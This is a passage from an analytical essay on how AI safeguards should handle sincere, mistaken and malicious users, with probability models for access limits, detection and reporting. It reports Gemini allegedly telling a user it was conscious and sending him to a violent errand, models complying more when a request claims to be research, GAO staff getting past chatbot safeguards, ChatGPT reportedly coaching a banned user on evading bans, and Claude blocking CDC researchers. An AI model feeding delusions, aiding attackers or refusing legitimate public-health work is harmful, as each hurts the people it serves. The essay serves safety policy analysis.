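People can also become dangerous after starting out with ordinary aims. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida. According to the lawsuit, he began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for tasks such as travel planning. After he switched to its voice mode, the chatbot told him that it was conscious and in love with him, and that federal agents were watching him to suppress evidence of AI consciousness.

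A man's family alleges that on 29 September Gemini sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck that was supposedly carrying a humanoid robot, along with any witnesses. He went, but no truck appeared. He later took his own life, and the family's lawsuit blames the chatbot for encouraging him. Google responded that the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play and that its models are "not perfect".

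If the family's account is right, accurate facts would have changed his decision, because there was no robot and no conspiracy. His values don't seem to have been unusual. But his main source of information was also the source of his delusion, and believing in hidden enemies gives a person reason to distrust anyone who denies they exist. He was willing to defer, but he trusted the chatbot's judgment over other people's, so advice to "defer to others" would have helped only if it had also specified whom to defer to.

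*The New Republic* presents Gavalas's case as one in which a chatbot *began* the radicalisation. The lawsuit gives one side's account, and nobody can know whether Gavalas would have developed a similar delusion without Gemini. In Bartkus's case, chat records connect AI to his research on explosives but not to his moral beliefs.

Even rare cases could matter. In an earlier example from the model, a rate of one very erratic person in every thousand gave a 27 per cent chance that someone in a random thousand would carry out an act worth −5. If chatbots doubled that rate, the chance would rise to 46 per cent. A study of average users would probably not detect the change.

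Grievances are harder to classify than delusions because they often contain some truth. A man who has lost his job unfairly may ask a chatbot whether his employer wronged him, and a sycophantic answer could be accurate about the injustice while encouraging his anger. Evidence might still calm him if he came to believe something false about his employer, but if he came to want revenge for its own sake, he would have moved from Ana's category to Ben's.

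### Malicious people who use sincere ones

An attacker who lacks the means may deceive someone who has them into carrying out the attack. In February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died soon afterwards. Both women said they thought they were taking part in a television prank. Prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against both, though one pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

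Ben could tell Ana a more flattering lie by posing as a vaccine developer and saying that children will die unless she shares her method. If several biologists could share it, he needs to fool only one, and the most optimistic is the easiest to fool. Suppose that sharing the method is worth −3, five biologists could do so, and σ is 1. Without deception, the chance that at least one of them shares it is about 0.7 per cent. If Ben's story raises all five biologists' estimates of that value by 2, the chance rises to 57.8 per cent. With twenty biologists, it would be 97 per cent.

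Unlike Ben, the biologists would want to know if they were wrong, so the usual remedies work on them. If the five decide by majority vote and Ben deceives only one of them, the chance that they approve falls below two in a million. If he deceives all five, the chance is about 3 per cent. Consultation therefore protects sincere people best when those they consult have information that doesn't come from the same liar. Ben may understand this and ask Ana to keep his request secret.

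An organisation can deceive its own members in much the same way. Many people in Aum, including some senior ones, appear not to have known the extent of its weapons programme. They recruited, worked and gave up their possessions because they thought they were helping to save the world. After the police raids, when leaders began to confess, between 80 and 90 per cent of members left. Fear and public hostility must explain some of those departures. Still, so many departures suggest that learning the facts changed many followers' decisions, even though the killers had known the facts and attacked anyway.

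### Whether ideological attackers are malicious or mistaken

The argument for calling ideological attackers malicious starts from their behavior. They plan to kill people who they know don't want to die. Better technical information makes them more dangerous, as it does Ben, and they have usually heard the objections already. Their sincerity is also nearly impossible to check. Almost any attacker can claim a noble cause, and Asahara adopted the view that killing could be merciful just when a witness was about to expose him. Treating such people as honest but misguided would reward those who justify their attacks most persuasively.

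The argument for calling these attackers mistaken is that many of them act on false beliefs and so do wrong by their own standards. If no hell awaits people who betray Aum, Taguchi's killers did him a terrible wrong, and a killer who truly meant to save him would have to agree. People with moral aims also have a conscience that others can appeal to. Some philosophers would go further and argue that moral claims are true or false in the same way as factual claims. On that view, V\* exists even when people's values differ, and Carl is wrong about it.

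Carl may well be mistaken about morality, but the model still doesn't fit him. It assumes that people's errors average zero and shrink as they get more evidence about the act. Carl's moral error wouldn't shrink even if he learned everything there is to know about the virus, and it doesn't make him any less willing to kill.

The case for "malicious" therefore seems stronger when the decision is who should get dangerous help. An AI company that gave Carl the method would cause the same deaths whether he hated humanity or pitied it. When the decision is whether to argue with someone, the label matters less than the beliefs their plan depends on. Suppose there are ten would-be attackers, each with a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, so that the chance of at least one successful attack is 65 per cent. If five of them are acting on a factual belief that evidence could change, persuading those five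 would lower the chance to 41 per cent. That would be well worth doing, though the evidence would not persuade the other five.

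## Choosing safeguards when motives cannot be seen

Ana, Ben and Carl could each ask the same AI system the same question about a virus. The company running it would have to decide what to allow before knowing whether the user wanted to help vaccine developers, start an outbreak, or end suffering by ending life. An argument that might stop Ana is worth making, but the company also needs a safeguard that works on Ben and Carl.

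### What each safeguard changes

Advice and warnings change a person's *judgment* of what an act would do. Liability and punishment change their *willingness* to act, as do deference norms, under which people follow a group's decision whatever they privately think. Limiting access to AI models and screening purchases change their *ability* to act. Detection lowers an attempt's *chance of success*, and resilience measures, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, reduce the *damage*.

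Advice, warnings and norms work only on someone who wants to avoid the harm. Liability and punishment rely on fear of loss, so they may restrain an extortionist who hopes to spend the money, but they could do little to deter Guy Bartkus, who blew himself up outside a fertility clinic. The remaining safeguards can work regardless of a person's motives.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Sincere (Ana) | Mixed (Carl) | Malicious (Ben) |
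|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, warnings | Judgment | Strong | Only if his plan rests on a factual error | None, or makes him more dangerous |
| Deference norms | Willingness | Strong if she accepts them | Weak | None |
| Liability, punishment | Willingness | Moderate | Weak | Strong only if he has something to lose |
| Limits on AI access | Ability | Strong unless she qualifies | Strong unless he qualifies | Strong unless he qualifies |
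| Screening of purchases | Ability | Strong if she needs materials | Strong if he needs materials | Strong if he needs materials |
| Detection | Chance of success | Weak unless a rule forbids the act | Strong if he leaves traces | Strong if he leaves traces |
| Resilience | Damage | Helps, but may encourage her | Helps | Helps |

Screening has the advantage of examining an order instead of a person. According to CybersecAsia, AI industry leaders have signed a letter urging the US Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check orders for sequences that could help someone create a harmful pathogen. Ana and Ben can post a method online without buying anything, so screening wouldn't stop either of them. But it could stop a reader who tried to use the method, and it would work equally well whichever of them had posted it.

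Resilience has the advantage of requiring no knowledge of anybody's motives, but it can increase the expected harm from well-meaning people. If better vaccines halve the deaths from Ben's virus, they halve the expected harm from Ben, provided that he is no more likely to attack. The vaccines also make Ana's act less bad, and so easier to mistake for a good one. Suppose they raise its true value, V\*, from −3 to −1.5. If her typical error, σ, stays at 1, her chance of acting rises from 0.13 to 6.7 per cent, and the expected harm from her mistakes becomes about 25 times as large. If her errors shrink in proportion to the stakes, her chance of acting doesn't change and the expected harm halves. Resilience is worth having, particularly against attackers, but people still need to be careful about what they publish.

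Someone choosing between safeguards may not know whether mistakes or attacks cause more of the risk. Suppose that better advice would prevent 90 per cent of mistakes and no attacks, while limits on access would prevent half of each. If mistakes account for 80 per cent of the expected harm, advice leaves 28 per cent of it and limits leave 50 per cent. If attacks account for 80 per cent, advice leaves 82 per cent and limits leave 50 per cent. An analyst who thinks the two situations equally likely should slightly prefer the limits, even though advice is much better in the first. Using both would leave 14 per cent of the harm in the first situation and 41 per cent in the second.

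### Why a request reveals so little

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes people's reasons for bringing up violence with chatbots as "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous". OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise the difference. That is possible when someone talks at length about a grudge, but a technical question may give no sign of its purpose, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same fact and ask for it in the same words.

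A system could ask why the person wants to know, but the reply is evidence only if sincere and malicious people tend to give different answers. If 90 per cent of researchers and 90 per cent of attackers say they are doing research, that answer doesn't change the odds that a given person is malicious.

Current models nonetheless give a user's stated purpose a lot of weight. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, tested 27 models on requests based on the ways terrorists use AI. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), by the non-profit's director, describes three versions of each request: one stated a harmful purpose, one gave no purpose, and one claimed to come from a researcher. Models complied with 17 per cent of the requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent of those that claimed to be research, though the technical content was identical.

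Refusing someone who announces a plan to kill people is plainly right, but attackers can learn not to announce their plans. The 42 per cent figure is therefore probably a better guide to what a moderately careful attacker would encounter.

Press coverage has muddled these figures. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) mentions more than 2,300 requests, suggests that a third of chatbots might help an extremist, and has the share of useful answers rising from 32 to 42 per cent when the request claims to be research. Tech Against Terrorism's own figures are different:

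- The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses in total, or about 92 for each model.
- About a third of the *responses*, not a third of the chatbots, gave usable help beyond what an ordinary web search would find.
- The rise with the research framing was from 17 to 42 per cent, and it measures how often models complied. The 32 per cent in DW's comparison is the overall share of responses that were useful.

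The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they refused at first but then supplied the content anyway. The warning in such an answer might make Ana, who is sincere, think again, but Ben can skip it and read the rest. Refusal rates also varied by subject. Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or buying firearms.

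Each test was a single question with no follow-up, so Hadley regards the results as a lower bound on what a persistent user could get. That seems right for a given model, but the average across models isn't a good measure of what the public uses. Twenty-three of the 27 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Other people had removed the safeguards from two of these, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Openness alone didn't determine the ranking, since Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest. The benchmark also graded only text, whereas uplift trials measure what people manage to do with it.

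Tech Against Terrorism has since run a larger test that is easily confused with the earlier one. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five of more than 130 models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That standard is sensible for a dangerous product because an attacker may need only one answer, but a model could fail after refusing nearly every request.

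In spring 2026, staff from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, all four produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. Two of the resulting plans involved explosives and two targeted the electricity grid. Each took less than 12 hours. GAO checked that the plans were feasible through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

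The safeguards refused, removed information or suspended an account in every case, but GAO's staff got past them each time using common techniques. The information wasn't new, but GAO says the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

GAO tested one plan on each platform, so its results can't show how often an attempt would succeed or which company's safeguards are strongest. Its staff may also have been more skilled than most would-be attackers, and nobody tried to carry out a plan. Still, the test illustrates how little a company can learn about a user's motives from a request. GAO's staff were only imitating attackers, so a company that suspended one of their accounts was acting against someone who meant no harm. A company whose chatbot then produced the plan had no way of knowing that the user was harmless.

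### What identity checks add

It is easier to claim to be a researcher than to prove it. In November 2026, Anthropic announced two versions of the same underlying model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Under this kind of arrangement, often called trusted access, the decision depends partly on the person or institution making the request, rather than only on the request.

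As a hypothetical example, suppose that one in every 1,000 people seeking dangerous help is malicious, and that a scheme like this admits 90 per cent of the sincere applicants and 5 per cent of the malicious ones. Only about one in 18,000 of the people it admits would be malicious. But it would also shut out a tenth of the sincere applicants, who may be disproportionately students, independent researchers and scientists in poor countries.

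Identity checks also use fear of loss as a deterrent, because an attacker whose name is on file is easier to find afterwards. The checks also help a company recognise someone it has already banned.

Ana would pass, however, because she has a real job, real qualifications and an honest reason for asking. She would then post the method online. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the 2001 anthrax letters, might have passed too. A scheme that checks only who people are may keep out most amateurs with bad intentions while giving stronger tools to the experts best placed to make a disastrous mistake. Trusted access therefore needs conditions on what users may do with the results, such as getting a second opinion before publishing anything dangerous. Ana would probably keep to such a condition if she had agreed to it, but no one could expect Ben to do so.

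None of this applies to a model that someone runs on their own computer. Hadley points out that such a user has no account, leaves no log with a provider and can't lose access. He doesn't oppose open models, but he wants developers to test before release whether others can remove the safeguards. He also thinks companies that run models for customers should check who is using versions with the safeguards removed. Limits on access to a company's best model therefore improve safety most while open models remain clearly less capable.

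### A thousand false alarms for each attacker

Companies can also watch for signs of malice in how people use a system. Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that one user in a million is malicious, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users there is one attacker, whom it will almost certainly catch, and it will also flag about 1,000 people who meant no harm. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is

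(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999)

which comes to about 0.1 per cent. A flag has raised the probability of malice a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand, and is still wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

Catching the last 1 per cent of attackers would hardly change the chance that a flagged person is malicious. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to about one in a million for that chance to reach 50 per cent.

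A narrower search is more practical. If the company applies the same detector only to people who ask for detailed help with dangerous viruses, and one in 1,000 of those people is malicious, then about half of those it flags will be attackers. Detection therefore works much better when the company looks closely at a few dangerous activities than when it scans everybody for bad intentions.

Human reviewers can reduce false accusations further. Suppose they correctly confirm 90 per cent of the attackers among the flagged users and wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the innocent people. About ten innocent people would then be confirmed for each attacker, and a confirmed user would have about an 8 per cent chance of being malicious. This estimate is optimistic, since reviewers read the same conversations that the software misjudged and are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

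### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to a secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

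O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the killer's account, and human reviewers decided that it broke the company's rules but saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for telling the police. After the attack, once the killer's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) cites an investigation which found that ChatGPT had reportedly given her tips on avoiding another ban.

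OpenAI's system had identified a future killer among hundreds of millions of users, which is about as much as a detector can be expected to do. The failure came later. A ban cuts off the chatbot's help only until the person opens another account or switches to a different chatbot. It doesn't change what the person wants, and it may leave the company less able to see what happens next.

Preventing an attack requires several steps to go right. Suppose that a company detects 90 per cent of future attackers and reports a fifth of them to the police, who stop half of the attacks they hear about. They would prevent 9 per cent of attacks. Raising detection to 99 per cent would increase this only to 9.9 per cent, whereas reporting three fifths of those detected would increase it to 27 per cent.

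More reports would also mean more reports about innocent people. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has loosened its criteria, so that it can report a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. O'Leary doesn't say in the letter how many other accounts OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria. Without that number, it's hard to tell whether the new threshold is better overall or just low enough to catch this one terrible case. It's also impossible to know what the police would have done with a report in June 2025, eight months before the attack, when the attacker may not yet have decided on it.

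OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued the company over that failure in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A month later, OpenAI was contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Much of what the public knows about the company's decision therefore comes from the company itself.

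The lawsuits threaten AI developers with losses, and developers respond to such threats far more reliably than suicidal attackers do. But because a company stands to pay much more for missing an attacker than for reporting an innocent person, it has good reason to report too many people.

### The cost of each mistake

How suspicious a company should be depends on what it plans to do with its suspicion. Suppose that refusing a sincere person costs 1, reporting an innocent person to the police costs 100, and either step, taken against a real attacker, averts harm worth 10,000. If p is the chance that the user is malicious, the company should refuse when

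p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 1

which is true if p is above about one in 10,000. The same reasoning puts the threshold for calling the police at about one in 100.

In the detection example, an ordinary user has a one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker and should get help. A user whom the detector has flagged has a one-in-1,000 chance and should get a refusal but no visit from the police. A user whose flag reviewers have confirmed has a chance of about 8 per cent and is worth reporting. A thousand false alarms for each attacker may therefore be tolerable if each one leaves a single question unanswered, but intolerable if each one leads to a police visit.

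Refusing a sincere person can sometimes do serious harm, though. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak of hantavirus, a virus carried by rodents that can kill people. If the harm of refusing a sincere person is 100 during an epidemic, the threshold for refusing rises to one in 100, and the flagged user should now get help. A company can account for this in ways a fixed rule can't, for example by arranging access for public health agencies before an emergency.

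Virologists, crime novelists and counter-terrorism researchers often ask alarming questions, so false alarms may also cause the same few people to be refused repeatedly. Some will switch to an openly available model that offers no warnings and leaves no record. Treating sincere people as attackers can therefore deprive them of advice and second opinions that would have worked, and these are people whose mistakes could be unusually dangerous.

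The opposite mistake, taking Ben for an honest colleague, is rarer but can be far worse. Someone who makes it may explain the dangers to him and let him help decide what to publish. If that led to a pandemic, the harm could outweigh that of many thousands of needless refusals. But for most questions, including many upsetting ones about violence, a malicious person gains so little from the answer that it makes more sense to trust everybody.

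Carl belongs in the same group as Ben for decisions about access. The questions about facts, disagreement and values become useful once a reviewer or a police officer is talking to Carl.

### Preventive policing and deradicalisation

Bostrom argues that a sufficiently dangerous technology would require much more drastic detection. In his easy-nukes world, where anybody could destroy a city with household materials, punishment would come too late and no threat would deter everyone. Society would survive only if the police could stop nearly every attempt during preparation. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. AI software would interpret the recordings, and an officer would look into anything suspicious, perhaps just by asking the wearer to explain.

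His demand for near-perfect policing follows from the arithmetic. If 1,000 people attempted an attack each year, police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still let about ten succeed. To keep the yearly chance of even one success below 1 per cent, they could miss no more than about one attempt in 100,000.

The same arithmetic gives critics of mass surveillance a strong argument. Suppose the detector from the earlier example monitored 8 billion people, and one in a million of them was planning an attack. It would miss 80 attackers, enough to destroy 80 cities in the easy-nukes world, and would flag about 8 million innocent people. Saving that world would require a far more accurate system, which nobody knows how to build.

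The other main objection is that a government able to detect every attack in preparation could also monitor protests, leaks and opposition meetings. A freedom tag would probably have prevented Daniel Ellsberg from copying the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom accepts that such powers could help a tyranny take hold and last, and he offers the tag as an illustration of what an extreme danger might demand, not as a policy for today. He argues that if a technology makes mass destruction easy, a society without these powers may not survive. One can accept this and still think the condition is far from met, since a biological attack currently takes much more than household materials, even with AI help.

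Ćirković would rather reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization. He proposes deradicalisation, and he fears that heavy surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to catch. If he is right that totalitarianism creates many such people, weakening totalitarian regimes and movements would help without anyone having to know an individual's motives. But it would be slow, and there is little evidence on how many potential attackers it would remove.

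How much deradicalisation would achieve depends on how many would-be attackers there are. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of success and one success is catastrophic. With 1,000 attackers, halving their number lowers the chance of catastrophe only from nearly 100 to 99.3 per cent. With ten, it lowers the chance from 9.6 to 4.9 per cent, about as much as police would achieve by halving each attacker's chance of success. Deradicalisation is therefore a poor answer to easy nukes, but a much better one while few people have both the wish and the means to cause a catastrophe. Limits on access to dangerous help can keep that number small for longer, which gives deradicalisation more time to work.
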